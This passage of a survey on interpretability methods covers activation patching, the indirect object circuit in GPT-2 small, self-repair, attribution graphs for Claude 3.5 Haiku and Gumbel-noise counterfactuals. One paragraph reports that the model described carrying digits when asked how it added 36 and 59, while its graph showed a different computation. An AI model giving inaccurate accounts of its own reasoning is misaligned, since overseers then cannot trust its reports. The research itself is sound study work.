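The dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. One backward pass, the operation used in training, gives the gradient for all components at once. A run on each prompt plus that backward pass therefore yields an estimate for every component. Edge attribution patching, one of the methods Li and Janson compare, scores connections this way and keeps those with the highest scores. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) credits such approximations with making patching usable at scale.

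The estimate can be badly wrong because a gradient describes only small changes. If a later unit computes max(0, a) and a is currently −1, the gradient is zero and so is the estimated effect, but patching a to 3 would raise the unit's output by 3. Exact patching is therefore still worthwhile for the components that matter most to a conclusion, including any whose low estimates are doubtful.

### The indirect object identification circuit

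*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known use of these methods. Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for one task. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that is said to carry out a task. The task here, indirect object identification, is to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John with the recipient's name. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the recipient's name a higher logit than the giver's 99.3% of the time, and the average difference across all of them was 3.56.

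One can solve the task by finding all the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 attention heads in seven groups do roughly this. They found these heads by working backwards from the output. For each head, they patched only its direct path to the logits, using activations from the same sentence with three unrelated names. A few heads in the last layers had large effects. They then looked for heads that influenced those heads, and so on towards the input.

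| Group | What the heads do | How Wang and colleagues tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers (3) | Attend to the recipient's name and raise its logit | Measured their attention, and whether they copy any name they attend to |
| Negative name movers (2) | Attend to names and lower their logits | Ran the same copying test with the sign reversed |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | Steer the name movers away from the giver | Patched only their paths into the name movers |
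| Duplicate token heads | Attend from a name's second mention to its first | Checked that they do so on random tokens |
| Induction heads | Detect the repeated name by another route | Ran repeated random sequences through the model |
| Previous token heads | Carry information about each word to the next position | Patched their paths into the induction heads |
| Backup name movers (8) | Act as name movers once those are gone | Repeated the search after removing the name movers |

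The evidence is most direct for the name movers. On average, they gave 59% of their attention to the recipient's name. To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads work through the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. When Wang and colleagues patched the paths from all four S-inhibition heads into those queries, the name movers attended less to the recipient and more to the giver. Further patches, in which some information matched the original sentence and some was inverted, showed that the S-inhibition heads pass on both which name to avoid and the position where it first occurred, and that the position matters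 more.

The signal in the S-inhibition heads comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching the outputs of these earlier heads from sentences where the giver's name first occurs in the other position produced at least 88% of the reduction in logit difference that came from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching from sentences with different names in the same positions produced less than 8% of it. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore signal the position of the repeated name, not which name it is. Patching from two well-chosen sets of prompts separates these two hypotheses, which a single ablation would not have distinguished.

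To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with that head's average output over the sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They call this match in performance faithfulness. The test was weak, because a reduced circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful.

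They also required completeness, meaning that the circuit and the full model should still perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but a search for the worst sets found some that left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, which is 87% of the original logit difference. Something outside the circuit could evidently perform much of the task. Third, they required every head to matter, and each one changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in some setting.

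The study also left the feedforward blocks running normally. The model can still do the task without any one of them, with few exceptions, but it fails if all the blocks after the first are removed together. Identifying the 26 heads therefore explains how attention moves the names around, but not the whole computation.

In later work, how well the circuit compared with alternatives depended on the type of ablation. Li and Janson used a search algorithm that found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% less loss than the hand-built one under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. If optimal ablation is the fairer test, the circuit Wang and colleagues built was already fairly close to the best of its size.

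### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find the backup heads. When they removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They suspected that the backup heads resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might help it keep working when parts are removed.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. Using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport an athlete plays, they compared how much each layer's output directly adds to the logit of the model's top answer with how far that logit falls when the layer's output is resampled from other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the direct contribution, although it should fall by at least that much because resampling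 can also disrupt later layers.

They traced the discrepancy to two changes in later layers. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late feedforward blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. So removing a layer that directly adds 2 to the right answer's logit might lower that logit by only 0.6, and an experimenter who ranked layers by the drop after removal would rank this one far too low.

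Whether later components really take over is less clear. Ahmad and colleagues, who report that the most systematic earlier study found self-repair noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism, argue that most of it is not a reaction at all. They varied the dose of the main true-or-false neurons and measured how much each of a set of later components contributed to the verdict. The results followed a straight line:

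contribution = own part + γ × dose

A component with a negative γ always works against the main neurons. Suppose its own part is 0.2 and γ is −0.5. It contributes −0.3 in the untouched model, where the dose is 1, and 0.2 at a dose of 0. The component follows the same rule at both doses, so nothing has switched on, even though the rise of 0.5 looks like a repair.

Of 81 later components that the main neurons can reach, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two further doses with a median error of 9% of the range. That range lies between the values on the true and the false statement, and the response levels off beyond it. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

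Other results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing ten heads involved in retrieving information, one after another, from the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The heads that suppress copying stopped pushing against the answer, much as Ahmad and colleagues would expect, but the backup heads also contributed more. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to selected backup heads didn't produce this increase, so those backup heads must respond to changes that reach them by other routes.

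The backup name movers behave in different ways. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, re-examined the four that most resemble ordinary name movers and found that three have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present, so they seem to contribute all along. Another head does act as a backup, since the loss from patching it rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are removed. A further head normally harms the task but helps once the name movers are removed.

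### Circuit scores depend on the ablation

The figure of 87% for the indirect object circuit depends on several choices that Wang and colleagues could reasonably have made differently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much. They score a circuit by the percentage of the full model's logit difference that survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated:

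logit difference recovered = 100 × (LD of the circuit) / (LD of the full model)

Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. The median was well over 100% when connections were ablated only at the positions the circuit specifies, the setup that most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed. Scores were lower with resampled values than with averages, and lower when ablating at every position instead of only the specified ones. Using more sentences to compute the average activations also raised the score.

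The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, averaging first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that the other order gives substantially higher scores on the real data.

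Some of these differences change the task the circuit has to perform. Zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit must include the components that work this out. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences keeps this information, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task and that there is no best circuit for a set of prompts alone. This seems right, and it means that two circuits may have different scores because they perform different tasks.

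Vaidyanathan and colleagues have since shown that the choice of altered prompt has a similar effect. One of the four induction heads ranks second of all 144 heads when the altered sentence has three unrelated names, but none of the four ranks in the top 26 when the altered sentence swaps the two names. After a swap, both the original and the altered sentence contain a repeated name, so comparing them cancels out the effect of the heads that detect the repetition.

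### Interactions between components

A patching score appears to belong to one component, but it also depends on the state of everything else. Take again the head that raised the logit difference of the altered run by 2.1, from −3.4 to −1.3. Suppose that putting its altered activation into the clean run lowers the logit difference from 3.6 to 2.2, a loss of 1.4. If the head contributed a fixed amount, the gain and the loss would be equal. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the gap between them the interaction:

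interaction = loss in the clean run − gain in the altered run

Here it is 1.4 − 2.1 = −0.7, so the head matters less when the rest of the network is already processing the clean prompt. One of the name movers in GPT-2 small is an extreme case. It raises the logit difference of the altered run by 2.575, more than any other head, but removing its signal from the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranks twelfth. The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads show the reverse pattern. They do almost nothing in an altered run with three different names, because there is no repetition to detect, but they matter in the clean run.

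Agreement between the two directions depends largely on how similar the prompts are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings of the heads in GPT-2 small and found a correlation of 0.996 for a task where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. The correlation was 0.509 for indirect object identification with three unrelated names, and it fell to 0.10 for a task about comparing years in the largest version of GPT-2. They show mathematically that this happens because the interaction is small when the patch moves the activations only a little, and zero when everything after the patch is linear.

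Components also interact, so single-head scores do not add up to the effect of a group. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing the three name movers and eight backups together had an effect of 1.30, while their eleven separate effects summed to 0.67. For a random group of the same size, the sum was close to the joint effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is gone.

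Testing every combination of heads is impossible in practice. *Slaying the Hydra* proposes averaging a component's effect over sets of components in which it interacts, while holding chosen later components at their clean values so they cannot compensate.

One can also test a particular pair of heads. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show what patching one head at a time can miss. Suppose that head A outputs a and head B outputs b, that b is normally 2a, and that the clean values are a = 1 and b = 2. Suppose also that the model's output includes the term (a − 1)(b − 2a). If the experimenter patches only A, setting a to 3, b becomes 6 and the term is zero. If she patches only B, setting b to 5, a is still 1 and the term is again zero. The term becomes nonzero only when she patches both heads, to 3 and 5, which makes it −2.

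Kadu and colleagues ran the missing test on one link of the indirect object circuit. They changed an S-inhibition head, set a name mover's output to fixed values, and measured how much the effect of that output changed. The median change was only 2.62% of the effect's typical size, and a second experiment on 24 new prompts gave a similar result. They treat the result as exploratory, but it fits the original account, in which S-inhibition heads change the name movers' output.

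### Perturbations of equal size

Removing a component also changes the residual stream, and any change of the same size might do as much harm. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, tested this in image classifiers. They replaced a block's output with its average and recorded the change to each entry of the vector. For the control, they applied the same changes to different entries. A change of (3, 0, −1) might become (0, −1, 3), which has the same length and is applied at the same point in the network but no longer corresponds to anything the block computed.

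In the smallest version of MambaVision, which combines attention with another kind of layer, removing one block lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The shuffled changes lowered it by almost the same amount, with an average difference of 0.016 points. The ranking of blocks by ablation score therefore mostly reflected how fragile the network is at each position, though someone who had seen only those scores would have attributed it to what the blocks compute.

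The result doesn't hold for every network. In two other image models, which use only attention, real ablation lowered performance more than the shuffled control did, by up to 4.2 points in one and 1.0 in the other. In some layers the control lowered it more, since shuffling can put large values where the network normally has small ones. The result also doesn't hold for groups of blocks. Removing all six attention blocks of the same MambaVision model lowered performance by 20.6 points, while shuffled changes to all six lowered it by 7.8, even when the shuffling kept the changes aligned with one another.

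For language models the available controls are less exact, and they support the view that content matters. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) compared patches from a matching item with patches from a randomly chosen different item. In all five models, the matching patch restored more than any of the 50 controls. In *DV-Lens* (2026), which changed weights rather than activations, intended changes succeeded 30.82% of the time and random changes of the same size 3.13%, with one random draw for each comparison. Neither study is a size-matched test of the heads in the indirect object circuit. Such a test would take little compute, and without one it is hard to trust a study that ranks components by small ablation effects.

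### Averages over a set of prompts

Almost all the numbers above are averages over prompts. Averaging reduces the noise from any one choice of names or replacement activation. An average is good evidence that a component affects a behaviour somewhere in the set, but much weaker evidence about a particular prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the indirect object circuit's score varied widely between sentences, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores get this large when the full model gives the two names almost equal probability, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Even without the outliers, the circuit matches the model on average partly because sentences where it scores too high offset those where it scores too low.

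An average can also merge different mechanisms. If a model used one head for half of the sentences and another head for the rest, each head's average effect would be half its effect on the sentences where the model uses it. A circuit containing both would look like a single mechanism, even though the model never uses both heads on the same sentence. The indirect object sentences come in two forms, depending on which name comes first, and Miller and colleagues found consistently higher scores for one form than the other. Heimersheim and Nanda add that patching results apply only to the kinds of prompt in the experiment, so a head that matters in all 15 templates might do nothing in a sentence built differently.

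Researchers can learn more from the runs they already have by reporting how the effect is distributed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported that their odd finding, that removing every head does less damage than removing the circuit alone, held for 860 of their 1,000 pairs of prompts. In the other 140, removing every head did at least as much damage, so anyone explaining the model's answer to one of those pairs would need that pair's own result.

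## Explaining a single output by what would have changed it

Explaining one answer means tracing and testing the computation that produced it. Researchers at Anthropic have done this in the most detail. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from the prompt to one output token. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes the method.

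### A readable stand-in for the model

A single neuron often takes part in several concepts, so Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's feedforward blocks using units that are easier to interpret, called features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feedforward output of that layer and every later one. Training penalises both errors in the reproduced outputs and having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by reading passages on which it is active and checking which output tokens it promotes.

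Replacing the feedforward blocks with features gives a model whose outputs often differ from the original's. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected model for each prompt. It reuses the attention weights from the original model's run on that prompt and adds an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce a block's output, so its activations and logits on that prompt match the original's exactly. The error terms have no interpretation, and the graph cannot show where they come from.

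With the attention weights fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a product:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if this exceeds a threshold. For example, a feature that promotes "Austin" might receive 3.0 from a Texas feature (an activation of 6 times a weight of 0.5), 1.2 from a feature for naming capitals and −0.4 from an error term. Its total input is 3.8, most of it from the Texas feature.

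Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. An algorithm removes the parts of the graph that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, with a 20% reduction in the share of behaviour explained. Researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

The stand-in may still reach the original model's output by different steps. To test this, researchers change a group of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph implies. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects. The procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some agreement with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

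### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph contains both routes. In the longer one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". There are also direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested the longer route by changing groups of features in the original model:

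| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives a completion that is not a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The "California" features came from a run on the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The last row therefore supports the claim that the model would have said "Sacramento" if it had represented the state as California. This counterfactual is an explanation in Woodward's sense, and it concerns a step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

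The swap shows that the state features, at the strength the researchers chose, can outweigh the direct link from Dallas to Austin, which was still in place. It does not show how much of the original answer came through the Texas features. The chosen strength may also be unnatural, because Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a group by setting its features to negative multiples of their usual values, and a feature's activation on ordinary text is never below zero. Replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state sometimes took a stronger injection. Removing only the direct link and checking whether the model still outputs "Austin" would better test what the longer route does by itself.

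### A rhyme chosen in advance

In another case, the model has to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It continues, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph shows features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line begins, although a model that produces one token at a time could have written most of the line before selecting a rhyme.

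When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and added a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break. If the intervention had merely disrupted the model, its effect would probably not have depended so sharply on position.

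They then injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which fits the scene but no longer rhymes. The injected feature clearly controls the ending, but the injection puts the model in a state it would rarely reach when rhyming with "light".

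Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or the transcoder has no features for some of the words.

### How much the graphs leave out

By their own estimate, Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there, they say, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues measured the gaps in several ways, partly on a small research model with 18 layers:

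| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| How often the uncorrected stand-in has the same most likely next token (18-layer model) | 50% |
| Error in reproducing the feedforward outputs | 11.5% (18-layer model), 21.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| Share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt instead of error terms (one example graph) | 61% |
| Rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of ablating it | 0.72 |

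The 50% figure covers only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones. The correlation of 0.72 suggests that the graphs are useful for choosing which experiments to run but can't reliably replace them. Long chains of steps are especially doubtful. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the stand-in and in the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

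The graph takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why a head attended where it did. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", but the graph shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model picks option B, 1945. The graph traces the "B" to features for text that follows that letter, but it doesn't show how the model recognised the right year.

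A graph also normally shows only active features, although an answer may depend on a feature being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, someone would need to find what kept the "can't answer" features inactive. Unusual prompts are even harder to explain, which is a serious weakness for auditors, who often care most about them. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the refusal could not be traced back to those words.

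### Keeping the random draw fixed

The model wrote the original rabbit line by taking the most likely token at each step, but chatbots usually sample each token at random. If someone edits a model that samples this way, reruns a prompt and gets a different sentence, the difference may come from the edit or from the random sampling. A counterfactual about one particular sentence therefore has to keep the random draws fixed.

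Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, do this by separating the randomness from the rest of the computation. At each step, the computer draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to that token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, where 90% of draws fall between about −1.1 and 3.0. This method picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. Because all the randomness is in these numbers, one can store them and use them again.

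In this example, an intervention lowers token A's score from 2.0 to 1.2 and raises token B's from 1.0 to 1.5. The table shows two runs with different recorded noise.

| Noise for A and B | Totals before | Choice before | Totals after | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 2.1 and 1.5 | A | 1.3 and 2.0 | B |
| 1.5 and 0.2 | 3.5 and 1.2 | A | 2.7 and 1.7 | A |

In the first run, the model would have chosen B under the intervention. In the second, it would still have chosen A, even though the intervention gives B a 57% chance in a fresh draw.

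For someone who knows that the model answered A but doesn't know the noise, the probability that the intervention would have switched the answer to B is about 42%. The intervention lowers the probability of A from 73% to 43%, and with the noise fixed, every run that changes goes from A to B. So of the runs that originally gave A, (73 − 43) / 73 would have given B. The changed model answers B 57% of the time, but that is an average over all runs, including those that originally gave B.

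If nobody recorded the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues infer it from the text. At each position, they draw random noise values that would have made the original model choose the observed token, then run the changed model with those values. Many sets of noise fit the same sentence, so this method gives a range of counterfactual sentences. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) describes a use in education. Researchers recover the noise behind a student's text and replay it with a different target score in the prompt, which keeps the new text close to the student's own.

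The result depends on the sampling method, even when two methods give each token the same probability. Another method gives each token a stretch of the line from 0 to 1, as long as its probability, and picks the token at a random point. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and an intervention changes them to 10%, 45% and 45%. If the random point is 0.6, it lies in B's stretch before the change (0.4 to 0.7) and in C's stretch after it (0.55 to 1). The answer would switch from B to C although the intervention raised the probability of both by the same amount.

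The Gumbel method rules this out, because the answer can switch only to a token that has become more probable relative to the original choice. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* and found that Gumbel sampling kept the counterfactual text closer to the original. Other sampling methods also restrict switches in this way but can give different counterfactuals, so choosing the Gumbel method is partly a convention. To explain what a deployed system wrote, one would ideally replay the random numbers from the sampler it used.

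### Side effects of edits on single sentences

Holding the noise fixed lets researchers check whether an edit meant to be narrow also changes unrelated text. Ravfogel and colleagues tested several edits to GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, two openly available models. For each edit, they took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and had the original model continue them for up to 25 tokens. They then generated the counterfactual continuations using the edited model and the same noise. If an edit had no effect on these prompts, every continuation would stay the same.

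None of the edits changed only what they were meant to change. The most precise ones used MEMIT, a method that changes feedforward weights to replace a single fact. One moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and another moved koalas from Australia to New Zealand. Even with these edits, the counterfactual sentences typically differed from the originals by 10–15%, measured by how many changes it takes to turn one into the other. For example, the koala edit also changed a moth's location from south-eastern Mexico to south-eastern Switzerland. Steering the models towards honesty or a different gender, and training one to follow instructions, altered unrelated text more.

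These distances partly reflect how text is generated. One different word changes the context for all the words after it, so a slight shift in probabilities can change the rest of a sentence. Of the five random examples that Ravfogel and colleagues print for each MEMIT edit, four are unchanged and one is substantially different.

The Louvre edit was less reliable on sentences about the Louvre itself. Of the counterfactuals to 75 sentences that mentioned the Louvre and Paris, 54.6% put the museum in Rome and the rest still put it in Paris. The edit also changed other details. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian and the founding date from 1308 to 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues count such changes as a failure to make a minimal edit, or as a sign of accidental associations in the model. But some of them seem reasonable, since a Louvre in Rome would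 presumably have had a different founder.

### Scoring explanations against rewritten texts

Many explanation methods estimate how much a concept, such as the quality of the food in a restaurant review, affected a model's output. To check such an estimate, one needs the same review with only the food changed. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) collected such texts in *CEBaB*. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 real reviews as if only the food, service, ambiance or noise had been different, which brought the total to 15,089 texts.

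The true effect for one review is the model's output on the rewritten text minus its output on the original. If a model gives the original a 70% chance of being positive and gives the version rewritten with bad food 20%, the effect is −50 percentage points, and a method that estimated −30 is off by 20. Abraham and colleagues averaged such errors over many pairs. A simple baseline beat almost all the published methods. It used another real review with the desired combination of good and bad aspects, and subtracted the model's output on the original from the model's output on that review.

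Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIBERTy* that human rewrites only approximate the true counterfactual. They instead generate texts from causal models they wrote for job applications, medical complaints and interviews with nurses. For a job application, the causal model sets the applicant's gender, education, work experience and other traits, and the noise for each trait is recorded. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from these values, a template and some background about the person. To produce a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues change one trait, recompute whatever depends on it, keep the noise, template and background, and have GPT-4o write the statement again. They have GPT-4o always choose the most likely token because, they say, sampling noise can't be tracked or held fixed. Ravfogel and colleagues' method does track sampling noise and hold it fixed, but it needs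 the model's logits.

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. The table gives average results for three of the methods. An error of 0 is perfect. The last column shows how often each method correctly ranked the effects of two changes.

| Method | Error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Find a similar real text, using a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 74% |
| Ask a language model to rewrite the text | 0.55 | 49% |
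| Erase the concept from the model's activations (medical texts only) | 0.65 | 46% |

Language-model rewriting had earlier outperformed matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate human editing well, which scores highly on CEBaB whether or not a human edit is the right counterfactual. The two benchmarks also use different kinds of counterfactual. CEBaB's writers kept everything else the same, but in *LIBERTy* a change of gender can also change the applicant's education and experience. "What if the form had said I was a man?" may have a different answer from "What if I had been born a man?", so an explanation should make clear which question it addresses.

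Erasing a symptom from the model's activations was a worse guide to its behaviour than finding a similar patient without the symptom. The erasure method removes only linearly encoded information, so this result does not discredit activation experiments in general. But it shows that changing activations and changing the text can have quite different effects, even when both are described as removing the same concept.

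*Walk the Talk?* (2025) extends this kind of test to language models' explanations of their own answers. It compares the concepts an explanation mentions with the concepts that affected the answer to that question. Such explanations can be plausible but wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model's graph instead showed one path estimating the sum as near 92 and another computing that the last digit was 5, which together give 95.

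### From one case to other inputs

The addition example is also the best evidence that a mechanism found on one prompt can apply to very different ones. One feature in that graph responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a list of academic references, where the model was about to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998, as the addition account implies. However, they already knew that the feature was active there, so they were not predicting behaviour on an input they had never examined.

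In other cases a feature's label does not carry over from one prompt to another. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Someone who had studied only one of these prompts might have suppressed a feature that promotes "during", seen the answer change, and wrongly expected the same feature to produce the word on all the others.

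The rabbit poem shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before it starts the line. This one verified case is enough to refute the claim that language models never plan ahead. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs" for this reason. The cases give little evidence of how common such mechanisms are, because the researchers chose them from the prompts on which their tools worked. The 70% success rate over 25 poems measures how often an injected word takes effect, so it doesn't show how often the model plans a word by itself.

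The Dallas case has the same limitation. Claude 3.5 Haiku might rely mainly on the state for one city and on a memorised link for another, especially if the second city often appears near its state capital in the training text. Both answers would be correct, but replacing the state features might change only the first. We can't tell from the Dallas graph which method the model would use for another city.

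## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known or planted

Nobody has independent knowledge of how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin, so its attribution graph can't be checked against a known mechanism. An intervention can produce the output the graph predicts through a route the network never uses on ordinary inputs, as with the extra unit in the two-unit example, and the output alone doesn't show which route produced it. To find out how often a method goes wrong this way, researchers need networks whose routes they already know.

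### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show the problem in a network with three hidden units. It takes one number, x, and outputs the same number:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

The third unit carries the number to the output. The first also holds it, but the output ignores h1. The second would strongly affect the output, but it is zero for every input. Suppose that we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5:

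| Patch | h1, h2, h3 afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| h1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h1 and h2 together | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Only the direction in which h1 and h2 rise equally | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Patching h1 and h2 together doesn't change the output, but patching one direction within them exactly reproduces the other run's output. The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched state is therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch picks up the difference between the runs from h1 but affects the output through h2, which it moves from 0 to 2. Makelov and colleagues call h1 disconnected and h2 dormant.

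Feedforward blocks have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each block has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix turns their activations into the 768 numbers that the block adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity therefore affect nothing later in the network.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the indirect object task. They chose a feedforward block between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which read that signal. Wang and colleagues had found that this block contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used Distributed Alignment Search to find one direction in the block, and another in the residual stream, that would make the model act as if the two names had swapped places. In the table, a reduction of 100% removes the model's preference for the correct name, and a reduction above 100% reverses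 it.

| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole block | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

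The direction in the residual stream passes every check. The direction in the block gets most of its effect from a part that cannot influence anything by itself, and patching the whole block slightly strengthens the correct answer. The test sentences had different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences, so the direction in the block was not simply overfitted to the training examples. Testing on new inputs exposed some of the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues trained, but it would not have exposed this direction.

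Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any feedforward block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The block's neurons will respond to the signal between the components, so activations along some disconnected direction will differ between prompts. Some other combination of neurons will write to the part of the residual stream that the later component reads. The block need not be trained for this to happen. They found an even stronger direction after replacing its weights with random numbers.

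### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop Distributed Alignment Search, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They accept the geometric argument and agree that such directions will be common in feedforward blocks, but they reject the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, and the researchers consider it normal for networks to represent things along directions that mix ignored and effective parts.

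Wu and colleagues also argue that the test leads people to reject good directions. In the three-unit network, h3 is plainly the right direction, but it too has a disconnected part, because raising h3 by 2 and lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they remove that part and patch from input 5 into input 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

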